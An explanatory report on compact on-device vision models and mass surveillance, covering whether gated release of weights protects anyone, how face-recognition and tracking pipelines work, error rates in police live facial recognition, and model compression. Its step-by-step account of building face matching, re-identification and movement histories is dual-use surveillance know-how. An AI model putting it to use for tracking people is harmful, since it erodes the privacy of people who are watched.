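# On-device vision models and mass surveillance: whether withholding code and weights is an effective safeguard

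## On-device vision models, mass surveillance and gated release

On-device vision models are image-recognition programs small enough to run inside the camera, phone or pair of glasses that takes the picture. They can detect people, follow them and recognise them again without sending any video to a data centre. This can help a blind pedestrian get around, but it can also help a police force or government track a whole population. Some researchers who build these models fear they will be used for surveillance. A few withhold the files needed to run them, or give the files only to applicants they have vetted, which is called gated release. Whether this protects anyone depends on who wants the model and what alternatives they have.

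### Models, code and weights

Computer vision is the branch of AI that deals with images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew et al., 2023), a study of three decades of papers and patents, describes the field's work as "measuring, mapping, recording, and monitoring the world" from such inputs. A vision model is a computer vision program that has learned its task from examples. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs an answer. The answer may be a label such as "bicycle", a set of boxes around the people in the scene, or a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person.

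An on-device vision model consists of code and weights. The code defines, trains and runs the model. The weights are numbers learned during training that determine what the calculation does with a given image. In symbols, y = f(x; θ), where x is the image, y the answer, f the calculation the code defines and θ the weights. A compact model may have only a few million weights, which can fit in a file no larger than a handful of photographs.

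Training is the search for good values of θ. The developer collects images with the right answers, runs the model on them, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this over the whole collection many times. Training takes most of the data, hardware and time. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce answers for new images. Someone with only the weights is often better off than someone with only the code, who still has to train the model, because research papers usually describe the calculation closely enough for another engineer to rewrite the code.

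Inference can run on a server or on the device. With server inference, the camera sends its video over a network to a data centre, where a large computer runs the model. With on-device inference, a chip in the camera or in a box nearby runs the model, and only the result needs to be sent, such as "one person, heading north, 14:02". The shift towards on-device analysis began years ago. A 2022 report by the UN human rights office to the Human Rights Council cited an estimate that fewer than 2 per cent of network cameras sold in 2010 had built-in video analysis, compared with more than 40 per cent by 2016. On-device inference makes a model harder to control because every unit that runs the model must contain its weights.

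### What counts as mass surveillance

Scholars disagree over whether the word "surveillance" should carry a judgement. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) compare two definitions. Ball, Haggerty and Lyon (2012) define surveillance neutrally, as "regard or attendance to a person" or to "factors presumed to be associated ..." that person. This definition doesn't imply harm, and it would include a nurse watching a patient. The media scholar Christian Fuchs defines surveillance negatively, as the gathering, storage, processing, assessment and use of information that "involves potential or actual harm, coercion, violence, asymmetric power relations", control, manipulation, domination or disciplinary power. Garcia and Katirai side with Fuchs, arguing that the military and police systems they study go well beyond observation.

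Fuchs gives four arguments against a neutral definition of surveillance. First, the French root of the word means watching over, which already implies a hierarchy. Second, a neutral term puts a parent's baby monitor and a state's data dragnet in the same category, which makes care and violence hard to tell apart. Third, if all systematic information gathering is surveillance, then "surveillance society" just means "information society". Fourth, if the word also covers harmless things, people who object to repressive systems can no longer use it to criticise them. Fuchs uses "monitoring" for the benign cases, such as a heart patient's continuous electrocardiogram or a school's fire detector. His examples of surveillance include speed cameras, shop loyalty cards and cameras on public transport. He grants that the line between the two categories is open to dispute.

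In *Surveillance Studies*, the sociologist Gary Marx (2015) defends a definition worded almost the same as the neutral one. He accepts that surveillance commonly involves differences of power and on balance favours the stronger side. But he argues that control is only one of its possible goals, and that including control in the definition makes it impossible to compare cases that involve control with cases that don't.

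Marx's neutral definition of surveillance is more useful for deciding whether to release a model. A developer has to find out whether a given use would do harm, and a definition that includes harm would settle that in advance. Even Fuchs holds that surveillance can be distinguished from monitoring only by its social setting and effects, not by the technology. A developer deciding whether to release weights can examine the technology but has, at best, an applicant's description of the setting. From here on, "surveillance" therefore has the neutral sense, and "mass surveillance" means the routine collection of data about a population, most of whom are not individually suspected of anything.

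The UN office considers that recording and analysing people's faces without their consent interferes with their right to privacy, whatever happens to the data afterwards.

*Surveillance by intelligence services*, a 2017 report from the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), distinguishes targeted surveillance, which presupposes prior suspicion of a particular person or organisation, from untargeted surveillance, which starts without it. The report dealt with intercepted communications, the setting in which European courts have mostly considered the matter. FRA's *Mass surveillance*, a 2025 factsheet on those courts' rulings, still tied the term to the large-scale collection of information from electronic communications. By then, the UN office had extended the term to surveillance of streets and stations.

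Cameras, unlike telephone taps, blur the line between targeted and mass surveillance. Suppose a police force sets up a camera with face recognition to find one wanted man in a crowd. The purpose is targeted, but the system has to capture and process the face of everyone who walks past, which is why the UN office calls the interference "mass and indiscriminate". Under the definition used here, a force that routinely runs such a camera is conducting mass surveillance even if its list of wanted people has only one name.

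Ordinary monitoring falls on the other side of the boundary. Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, describes it as observation with a connotation of regular checking and reporting over time, and notes that people in workplaces use "monitoring" and "surveillance" interchangeably. A counter that records how many people pass through a door, but keeps nothing about any of them, is monitoring in the sense used here, as is a sensor that checks a machine for overheating. The boundary depends on what the system records, which an operator can change later. The UN office warns that cities can repurpose traffic-flow cameras to track individuals.

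Number-plate readers show how far such a system can spread before the public reacts. The American company Flock Safety sells cameras that read the plates of passing cars, mainly for use by police. A US Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on 23 September 2026 on what its title called "Flock's Nationwide AI Surveillance Network". *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026), an opinion piece by two staff members of digital-rights groups, reports that more than 130 cities in 20 states have ended their contracts with the company. The cameras record vehicles, not faces, but most of the drivers are not suspected of a crime.

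### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A person detector, which takes an image and returns a box around each human figure, is a clear example. Glasses for a blind pedestrian can use the box to warn that someone is in the way, while a street camera can use it as the first step towards following that person to the next corner. Both products can run identical weights, so no one can tell from the weights file which product it will be used in.

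Kalluri and colleagues studied how often vision research leads to surveillance. They read 100 papers from the field's leading conference and 100 patents that cite such papers, and found that 90 per cent enabled the extraction of data about humans and 68 per cent dealt specifically with bodies or body parts. They then analysed the whole collection by computer. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from half in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s. The count is generous, since a patent counts as a surveillance patent if it contains any one of a set of surveillance-related words, and it leaves out papers that no patent cites. Still, the people who wrote the documents proposed these uses themselves. Kalluri and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that surveillance is an unintended use of the field's work by a few bad actors.

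Garcia and Katirai examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found documented military ties for 29 per cent and surveillance ties for another 15 per cent. They concede that this kind of correlation cannot show that a particular piece of research was used in a particular system.

Their two case studies are more directly relevant to screening. One is a 2020 competition, with 151 participants, to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. The prize money came from AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company whose main clients are Israeli authorities. Face recognition that works equally well on darker skin is fairer, but it is also better at tracking the people it used to misidentify. The other is research on finding buried landmines from the air, funded by a NATO programme. Mine clearance saves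 civilian lives, but an army could use the same methods to clear a path for an advance. A developer who vets applicants has little to go on besides their stated aims and their funders. A developer who considered only the aims would have approved both projects, and one who considered only the funders might have rejected both.

### Forms of release

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing lie several intermediate steps. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access. For compact vision models a shorter list is enough:

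- Open: anyone can download the code and the weights, and in the fullest version the training data too.
- Licensed: anyone can download them, but the terms forbid certain uses.
- Gated: the developer sends the files only to applicants who meet its conditions.
- Remote access only: the model stays on the developer's server, and users send in images and get answers back.
- Withheld: the developer keeps the files and publishes at most a description.

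A developer can also treat the components differently, for instance by publishing the code but gating the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which components are included. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes gates that require only registration from those that set real prerequisites.

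Remote access gives a developer the most control short of withholding. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this approach, called structured access, in which the developer offers the capability through an interface and so can enforce its rules, monitor users and cut them off. A gated download offers much less control, because the developer's technical control ends once the user has the file. But remote access is hardly an option for an on-device model, because it requires the network connection and data centre that the device was meant to do without. A developer who wants to restrict a model that runs on other people's hardware therefore has to fall back on a licence or a gate.

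Most of this thinking was developed for large generative systems, and its advice does not carry over easily to small vision models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* advises against unrestricted release for the most capable systems, which do not include person detectors. Researchers who work on compact models may see no reason to restrict release at all. *RPFQ-ViT* (2026), a paper on compressing vision models into fewer bits, includes a checklist question about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse and marks it as not applicable because the work concerns standard image classifiers. That answer is reasonable for those classifiers, but a method that shrinks a classifier may also shrink a model that recognises people.

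### The argument for withholding

The case for a gate as a safeguard against mass surveillance is a chain of four conditions. For a given abuser, all of them have to hold:

1. The model matters to the abuser. With it, the abuser can watch people who would otherwise go unwatched, or can watch them at much lower cost.
2. The abuser has no adequate substitute, meaning no other model, product or service that does the job well enough.
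3. The gate stops the abuser. The developer's screening recognises the applicant, or someone applying on the abuser's behalf, and refuses.
4. No copy escapes. Nobody who passes the gate leaks the weights or passes them on, and nobody pulls them out of a device that contains them.

The later sections test each of these conditions. All of them must hold, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. For example, even perfect screening does not stop a police force that can buy an equivalent camera. The harm that a gate prevents is roughly the harm the abuser would do with the model, multiplied by the probability that each condition holds given the ones before it. The second condition corresponds to what writers on AI release call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what substitutes already allow. Conditions can also hold partially. A gate that delays an abuser by six months,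 or forces the use of a less accurate model, still prevents some harm.

How well gated release works also depends on who the abuser is. Fuchs notes that gathering data about many people takes time, money and organisation, so states and corporations are better placed to do it than anyone else. They are also best able to buy or train a substitute model. Gated release may therefore do less against the actors most likely to carry out mass surveillance than against a stalker or a small firm.

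## How a camera image becomes a record of a person

Face recognition is a chain of small programs, each of which works on the output of the one before. One example is a system that journalists found in June 2026 in the phone app for Meta's smart glasses. Its parts were stored on ordinary phones, so outsiders could examine them. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* describes the feature, internally named NameTag, which would identify people in front of the glasses' camera and alert the wearer. Meta never switched it on for users.

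An analysis on the Buchodi website found three models in the app: a 3.4 MB face detector, a 117 KB aligner and a 96 MB embedding model, which turns each face into a list of 2,048 numbers. The app also had a local index for finding similar lists, and code for storing faces that matched nobody.

### From pixels to a match

The detector takes a single video frame and returns a box around each face, with a confidence score. It usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same face, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. A detector can be small because it only has to tell faces from everything else, not one face from another. But detectors miss faces that are small, dark, turned away or hidden, and the later models never receive a face that the detector misses.

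Facial recognition can miss people whose faces are hidden in a crowd. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software that police in London and South Wales were using to scan crowds. It recognised 90 per cent of people on the watchlist aged 20 or over but only 83 per cent of younger ones. Mansfield attributed the gap partly to height, because taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones and the under-18s had all come on the busiest day.

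The aligner finds a few fixed points inside the box, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The program then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until these points land in standard positions. In symbols, a pixel at position p moves to sRp + t, where s is a scale, R a rotation and t a shift. The output is a small, upright picture of a face, so the next model doesn't have to handle tilted heads. Alignment can't restore parts of the face that the camera didn't capture. A face in profile shows only one eye, so the aligner has to estimate where the other one is, and a bad estimate distorts the results of every later step.

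The embedding model performs the hardest step and is by far the largest of the three. It takes the aligned picture and returns an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. The model also works on people who were not in its training data, so an operator needs only one photograph, and no further training, to add someone to a watchlist, the set of stored embeddings to search for.

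None of the 2,048 numbers in Meta's app has to correspond to a readable measurement such as the distance between the eyes, and two people can have lists of numbers close enough to cause a false match. EFF, an American digital-rights group, is therefore simplifying when it describes the numbers as "uniquely representing the positioning of a person's facial features". The lists also take little storage. If each number takes four bytes, one face takes about 8 KB and 10,000 faces about 82 MB, which is less than the embedding model itself.

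To compare two faces, a program compares their embeddings, most often by cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each:

s(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, drawn as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With only two numbers per face, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. A search repeats this calculation for every stored face and keeps the highest score. For 10,000 faces with 2,048 numbers each, that takes about 20 million multiplications, which a phone can do easily. An index like the one in Meta's app speeds up longer searches by grouping similar embeddings, so the program can skip most of them.

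The system reports a match if s is at or above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it makes fewer false matches but misses more of the people the operator is looking for. No setting avoids both errors, because photographs of two strangers sometimes look more alike than two photographs of the same person. Grother, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes in a set of slides that the system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy".

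Scores from different products have no common scale, so a threshold means little without its error rate. Grother's slides compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gives the pair a score of 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gives 0.4118. Both are strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gives 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but about one in 500 pairs of different people would reach it, and the slides count it as a failed match.

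The last step is storage. A record might contain the embedding, a cropped picture, the time, the camera's location and the name of any match. The operator also has to decide what happens to the data of people who match nobody. London's Metropolitan Police states in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that it immediately and permanently deletes the biometrics of passers-by who are not wanted. The code in Meta's app, by contrast, provided for keeping unmatched faces. Whether a system keeps a record of strangers is a storage choice, separate from how well it recognises people.

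EFF confirmed that the code was present in Meta's app by static analysis, which means examining a program's files without running them. This can show which models an app contains and how they connect, but not how often they would be wrong on a real street. EFF also cites a researcher who added a face to the app's database by hand, but because the researcher supplied the face, the test doesn't show where Meta would have got faces and names for ordinary users. EFF called the code "active", while WIRED reported that the feature was never active for users. Both descriptions can be true if the functions could run but nothing in the released app allowed a customer to start them.

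### Following people without their faces

A system can follow someone without ever capturing their face. The simplest method is to track them within one camera's view by linking the boxes that a person detector draws in successive frames. At 25 frames a second, someone walking at a normal pace moves about six centimetres between frames, so the new box almost covers the old one. Many trackers measure this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They also use each person's recent speed to predict where that person will be next. The output is a track, which records one person's path through the scene under a temporary number. Trackers fail mostly when people cross or pass behind something, and can then swap two people's numbers.

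Tracks end at the edge of the picture. To pick up the same person on another camera, an operator needs person re-identification, which works much like face recognition but uses the whole body. The model takes a cropped image of a person and returns an embedding that reflects clothing, build, hair and bags, and the program looks for similar embeddings from other cameras. This works even when people face away from the camera or are too distant for a usable face. Because much of the comparison depends on clothing, the program may lose someone who takes off a red coat, or merge two colleagues in the same uniform into one person. Re-identification is therefore best at linking sightings within a single day.

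Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. A typical system cuts the person's outline out of each frame and computes an embedding from the sequence of outlines over one or more strides. It needs a few seconds of video, and the result can change with shoes, a heavy bag or a different camera angle. It can still work when the person changes clothes or covers their face.

In a number-plate reader, one model finds the plate, another reads the characters, and the program searches a list for that exact string, without needing a similarity score. If the reader confuses an 8 with a B, it may report the wrong car. A correct reading identifies a vehicle and, through a government register, usually the person responsible for it, who may not be the driver. Sightings months apart are easy to connect because a plate, unlike a coat, stays the same for years.

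An operator who searches by text description doesn't need a picture of the target. A developer trains a model on captioned images so that a picture and a matching phrase get similar embeddings. The operator can type "woman in a yellow coat with a pram", and the program ranks stored pictures by their similarity to the phrase. Many people may fit a description, and such models can mix up which garment has which colour. The method is still powerful because the operator doesn't have to decide what to look for until after the event. Anyone who has kept the pictures, or their embeddings, can search last month's crowd for people with a certain banner or style of dress.

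### From sightings to a movement history

Each of these methods produces sightings, which are entries with a place, a time and something to compare. A movement history is a chain of sightings that a program has matched to the same person. Suppose one camera records a person leaving a station at 08:04 and another, 600 metres away, records a similar figure at 08:11. The program checks whether someone could have walked that distance in seven minutes, compares the embeddings and joins the two entries. Knowing the distance limits the search to people who reached the second camera within a few minutes of the expected time, perhaps fifty instead of the day's many thousands, which reduces the chance of choosing the wrong person.

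Errors build up along the chain. If each link is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten links is entirely right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 90 per cent per link, it is entirely right about 35 per cent of the time. An occasional strong identifier, such as a clear face or a number plate, can confirm the chain or correct it by breaking it at that point.

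A history of sightings can begin without a name. Records of an unnamed person who leaves the same building each morning and enters the same office half an hour later already come close to identifying them. A single face match at any time then attaches a name to all of those records, including ones made before anyone was interested in that person. An operator who keeps unmatched faces with times and places can therefore trace the past movements of someone newly added to the watchlist. If the operator deletes unmatched faces, the new entry can only match future sightings.

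### Why rare errors add up in a crowd

A watchlist search makes many comparisons, so a tiny error rate per comparison can become a large error rate per search. NIST calls the first the false match rate, which is how often images of two different people score at or above the threshold. It calls the second the false positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not on the list returns a name.

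The probability that a passer-by who is not on the list triggers a false alert is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false match rate, N is the number of faces on the list, and the comparisons are assumed to be independent. When N × f is small, the probability is close to N × f. With 10,000 people on the list and a false match rate of one in a million, it is about 1 per cent. If a million people pass the cameras in a day, the system raises about 10,000 false alerts.

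The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many listed people are in the crowd. If 100 of them pass and the system catches 90, the operator has 90 correct alerts among roughly 10,090, which is less than 1 per cent. An officer who acts on an alert will therefore almost always stop the wrong person, even though the system wrongly matches only one in a million pairs of faces.

The longer the list of faces, the more false matches there are. At the same false match rate of one in a million, glasses with a personal list of 500 acquaintances would mistake about one stranger in 2,000 for someone on the list. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that Meta also held a licence for outside software that covered up to 10 million face templates. No evidence suggests that Meta had a list that long, but if it did, each passer-by would falsely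 match about ten people on it, on average.

When police search for the person in a photograph after the event, the software typically returns the closest faces in the database in order of similarity, without necessarily applying a threshold. In Mansfield's test, the NEC software put the right person first in every such search of a list of 178,400 images, but every person in the test photographs was on the list. If the person is not on the list, a ranked search without a threshold still returns someone, and an investigator has to recognise that the top result is wrong.

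### Laboratory and police results

Real systems do much better than one false match in a million. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in NIST's July 2024 search results, NEC's algorithm missed 0.15 per cent of listed people with one false positive per thousand searches. According to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the vendor IDEMIA reported first place in every mugshot scenario in August 2026, including searches of 12 million people, and cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40 per cent from its 2025 entry. To produce only one false positive per thousand searches of a list of 12 million people, an algorithm would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion.

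These figures don't apply directly to a street. The main collection in a 2019 NIST report consisted of 26.6 million "reasonably well-controlled" portrait photographs, whereas people in a crowd look down, turn away and walk behind each other. Even at one false positive per thousand searches, a system that searched for a match for each of a million passers-by a day would produce 1,000 false alerts daily.

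Street tests better show how often the software misses people. In 2022, police in London and Cardiff sent 401 volunteers through the crowds at five live deployments, about ten times each. Mansfield replayed the footage through the NEC software with a list of 10,000 faces and the default threshold of 0.6. The software identified 89 per cent of listed volunteers and raised a false alert for about one unlisted person in 6,000. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same footage to test a rival product. At a threshold of 55 on its own scale, that product also identified 89 per cent. With a list of 18,000 faces, it would be expected to raise a false alert for one person in 5,700.

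Both catch rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. The volunteers' list photographs were taken on the same day as the video, while a police photograph may be years old. The volunteers also knew not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras.

In the Corsight test, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 eliminated every false alert but reduced the share of listed people caught from 94 to 83 per cent. At 45, with a list of 180,000 faces, 5 per cent of Black women's walks produced a false alert, compared with none of white women's. Those alerts tended to involve the same people, with 27 volunteers accounting for all 48, so someone who resembles a listed person can expect to be flagged repeatedly.

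London's police use a strict threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026, all at 0.64, a setting at which Mansfield saw no false alerts at all. The rows add up to about 295 deployments, 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, or one for every 270,000 faces. The watchlists held between about 15,000 and 18,800 images. Multiplying the length of the list by the number of faces per false alert gives a rough false match rate for each system:

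| Case | Faces on list | False alerts per unlisted face | Approximate false match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| NEC at 0.6, Mansfield | 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 60 million |
| Corsight at 55, National Physical Laboratory | 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 100 million |
| London in 2026 at 0.64, Metropolitan Police | about 18,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 5 billion |

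London's list is longer than the one in the worked example, which alone would mean more false alerts, but its threshold more than offsets this. At one false match in a million, London's 4.65 million faces would have produced more than 80,000 false alerts instead of 17. Even at the rate Mansfield measured for a threshold of 0.6, they would have produced about 1,400. The comparison is rough because the police estimate the number of faces and the laboratory rates are based on a handful of false alerts.

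The gap between these rates also means that withholding a model affects some users more than others. For a police force with 18,000 faces on its list, a substitute with a false match rate a hundred times higher would turn 17 false alerts into about 1,700, unless the force raised the threshold and accepted more misses. The same loss of quality would hardly matter to a stalker looking for one person. With one face on the list and a false match rate of one in a million, a camera that scans 1,000 strangers a day would raise a false alert about once every three years.

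The police report false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which is the most favourable way to state their error rate. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, or 0.0003 per cent. The UK Parliament's science and technology office, POST, gives the number of alerts for that period as 2,077, so about 0.5 per cent of alerts were wrong. That second figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. POST associates these results with a threshold of 0.6. At the rate Mansfield measured for that threshold, checking three million faces against a list of 10,000 would have produced about 500 false alerts, so the force was probably already using a stricter threshold.

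Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force considered the sample too small to be significant, but it is still some evidence of a disparity. Even if 40 per cent of the people scanned had been Black, the probability of eight or more out of ten by chance would be only about 1 in 80. The watchlist may be part of the explanation, along with the model, since a list with more Black faces gives each Black passer-by more chances of a false match.

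None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Human review of this kind is practical with ten false alerts a year, but would be much harder with 10,000 a day.

Police can't count the wanted people who walked past unnoticed, so the share that the system catches has to be estimated from tests with volunteers. At a match threshold of 0.64, that share is likely to be somewhat below the 89 per cent that Mansfield measured at 0.6. Correct alerts are not always useful either. The 2,067 correct alerts in the year to September 2025 led to 962 arrests.

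The number of correct alerts also depends heavily on where the cameras are. The police scanned about 39,700 faces at Brixton in south London on 14 May 2026 and received 25 alerts. In Knightsbridge, a wealthy shopping district, they scanned about 11,800 faces and received one. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows the same pattern with lists of about 9,000 faces. The force received eight alerts from 7,397 faces scanned in the city centre on 5 January, but only two from 12,113 at the airport nine days later.

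A system can therefore be accurate and still find almost nothing. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the railway police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced only one false match, a lower error rate than the Metropolitan Police's, but no arrests came directly from face recognition.

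## How vision models are made small enough for cameras and phones

The three face-recognition models in Meta's app take up about 100 MB, which fits on a phone but not on many cameras. *PicoSAM2* (Bonazzi, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) uses Sony's IMX500, an image sensor with a built-in AI processor, which only accepts models smaller than 8 MB. Developers can get a model under such limits in several ways, and most compact models combine two or more of them.

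### The limits of a device

A device needs storage to hold a model's weights and working memory to hold the intermediate results. Both are scarce on a microcontroller, the single-chip computer inside a cheap sensor. *TinySSL* (Wilson, 2026) gives typical figures of 1–2 MB of storage and 256–512 KB of working memory. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels takes 1.2 MB at one byte per colour value, so the whole picture wouldn't fit in working memory.

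Speed is also limited. The IMX500 has 2,304 units for multiplying and adding, and its processor runs at 262.5 million cycles a second. At one multiplication per unit per cycle, the sensor would do about 600 billion a second. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, which the detector, aligner and embedding model in a face-recognition system have to share.

Every calculation drains the battery and produces heat. A battery that stores half a watt-hour can run a one-watt processor for half an hour. Heat is a problem for smart glasses because they have no room for a fan and rest against the wearer's skin. A phone that gets too hot slows its processor down, so a speed measured in a short test may not last through an hour of video. Specialised chips help a lot. At the efficiency Bonazzi and colleagues give for the IMX500, its processor would need only about a quarter of a watt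 at full speed.

### Efficient layers

Many vision models consist mainly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches each kernel's pattern. This produces a stack of maps, called channels, which the next layer combines into new ones.

Suppose a layer has M input channels, N output channels and kernels K pixels wide. An ordinary layer uses a separate K × K kernel for every pair of input and output channels, so each position in the image takes K² × M × N multiplications. A depthwise separable layer does the work in two steps. It first applies one K × K kernel to each input channel on its own, which takes K² × M multiplications. It then mixes the channels at that position with 1 × 1 kernels, which takes another M × N. Compared with the ordinary layer, the cost is:

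(K² × M + M × N) / (K² × M × N) = 1/N + 1/K²

A depthwise separable convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel and 256 output channels needs 1/256 + 1/9 ≈ 0.115 times as many multiplications as a standard convolution, a reduction of about 8.7 times. With 128 input channels, the number per position falls from 294,912 to 33,920. The number of weights falls by the same factor, because each weight is used once per position. With a 3 × 3 kernel, the reduction is always less than a factor of nine, however many channels the layer has.

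Bonazzi and colleagues used such layers in PicoSAM2, a model with 1.3 million parameters that outlines whatever object is at the centre of a picture. It needs 336 million multiplications per picture, while the largest version of Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which does a similar job, needs almost 3 trillion. Most of that difference comes from making the whole network smaller, since the layers alone could reduce the number of multiplications by at most a factor of nine.

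A model's speed has to be measured on the device that will run it, because fewer multiplications don't always make a model proportionately faster. PicoSAM2 performs about 86 multiplications per cycle on the IMX500, less than 4 per cent of what the sensor's 2,304 units could do, probably because moving the data takes longer than multiplying it. *FaceLiVTv2* (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two face-recognition models that need almost the same number of operations. On an iPhone 15 Pro, the paper's own model took 0.71 milliseconds per face and the older EdgeFace-S took 9.89. The gap was much smaller on the graphics processor of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, where the two models took 5.45 and 6.85 milliseconds.

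### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers, and calculating with them, in fewer bits. Developers usually train with 32 bits per number. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but it needs a quarter of the space, and many small chips process 8-bit numbers much faster. To convert a set of numbers, a program finds their range, divides it into 255 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest step. For numbers between 0 and 6, each step is 6/255, or about 0.0235, so 1.3 rounds to step 55, which represents about 1.294.

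A few very large numbers can ruin this, because they stretch the range and make every step bigger. The table shows four numbers after rounding with three different ranges:

| Original number | Range 0 to 6 | Range 0 to 209.8 | Range 0 to 4,547.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.294 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 2.894 | 3.29 | 0 |
| 6.0 | 6.000 | 5.76 | 0 |

In *ReLU-CLIP*, a developer who publishes as jiaheguo521 quantised 18 models to 8 bits and tested them on sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The best lost 0.10 percentage points of accuracy, falling from 68.35 to 68.25 per cent. Another fell from 70.70 to 12.09 per cent because some of its intermediate results were very large. When the developer trained the same network with those results capped at 6, it lost less than two points, falling from 69.09 to 67.27 per cent. How much accuracy a model keeps after quantisation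 therefore depends partly on choices its developer makes before training.

Reducing PicoSAM2's numerical precision to 8 bits shrank it from 4.87 MB to 1.22 MB. Its average overlap with the correct outlines (mean intersection over union) fell from 51.9 to 50.5 per cent on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and rose from 44.9 to 45.1 per cent on LVIS, another collection.

### Pruning and distillation

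Pruning removes weights that contribute little to a model's output. A developer can set the smallest weights to zero individually, but this only saves time on a chip that can skip zeros. Channel pruning removes whole kernels and the channels they produce, which leaves a smaller ordinary layer that any chip can run. Because each layer's output is the next layer's input, halving the channels throughout a network leaves its ordinary convolutional layers with about a quarter of their weights. Developers usually train a pruned model further to recover some of the lost accuracy.

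Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For PicoSAM2 the teacher was SAM 2, the successor to SAM. The training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

L = λ × (difference from the teacher) + (1 − λ) × (difference from the correct outline)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the teacher is more confident. Compared with training on correct outlines alone, distillation raised the score on LVIS from 41.4 to 44.9 per cent but lowered it on COCO from 53.0 to 51.9 per cent.

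A student can be hundreds of times smaller than its teacher. In *EfficientSAM3*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distilled the image encoder of SAM 3, the next model in the series, into nine students. The encoder, which turns a picture into embeddings, has 462 million parameters. The smallest student has 0.68 million and reached an overlap of 61.6 per cent on COCO, while the best has 15 million and reached 66.3 per cent. Because a student learns from its teacher's outputs, distillation is also one way to replace a model whose weights are withheld.

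A larger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (Zhu, Suri and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a way to train small encoders for many tasks. The method combines three large specialist models into one teacher with 1.9 billion parameters, distills that teacher into students with 6 to 89 million parameters, and finishes by training on pictures of several sizes. Using a 7-billion-parameter teacher instead lowered the 86-million-parameter student's score for reading text in pictures from 50.4 to 48.5.

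On some tasks, the final training stage seems to have mattered more than the combined teacher, which Zhu and colleagues stress. In a test of labelling every pixel in a scene, the student scored 41.9 when it learned directly from the three specialists and 43.3 when it learned from the combined teacher. The final stage, which trained it on several picture sizes, raised the score to 52.4.

### Saving working memory

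A model with few weights can still need a lot of working memory, because its first layers produce many feature maps, each nearly as large as the picture. The usual remedy is pooling, which replaces each small block of values in a map, often 2 × 2, with its average or maximum. Larger blocks save more memory but lose more detail.

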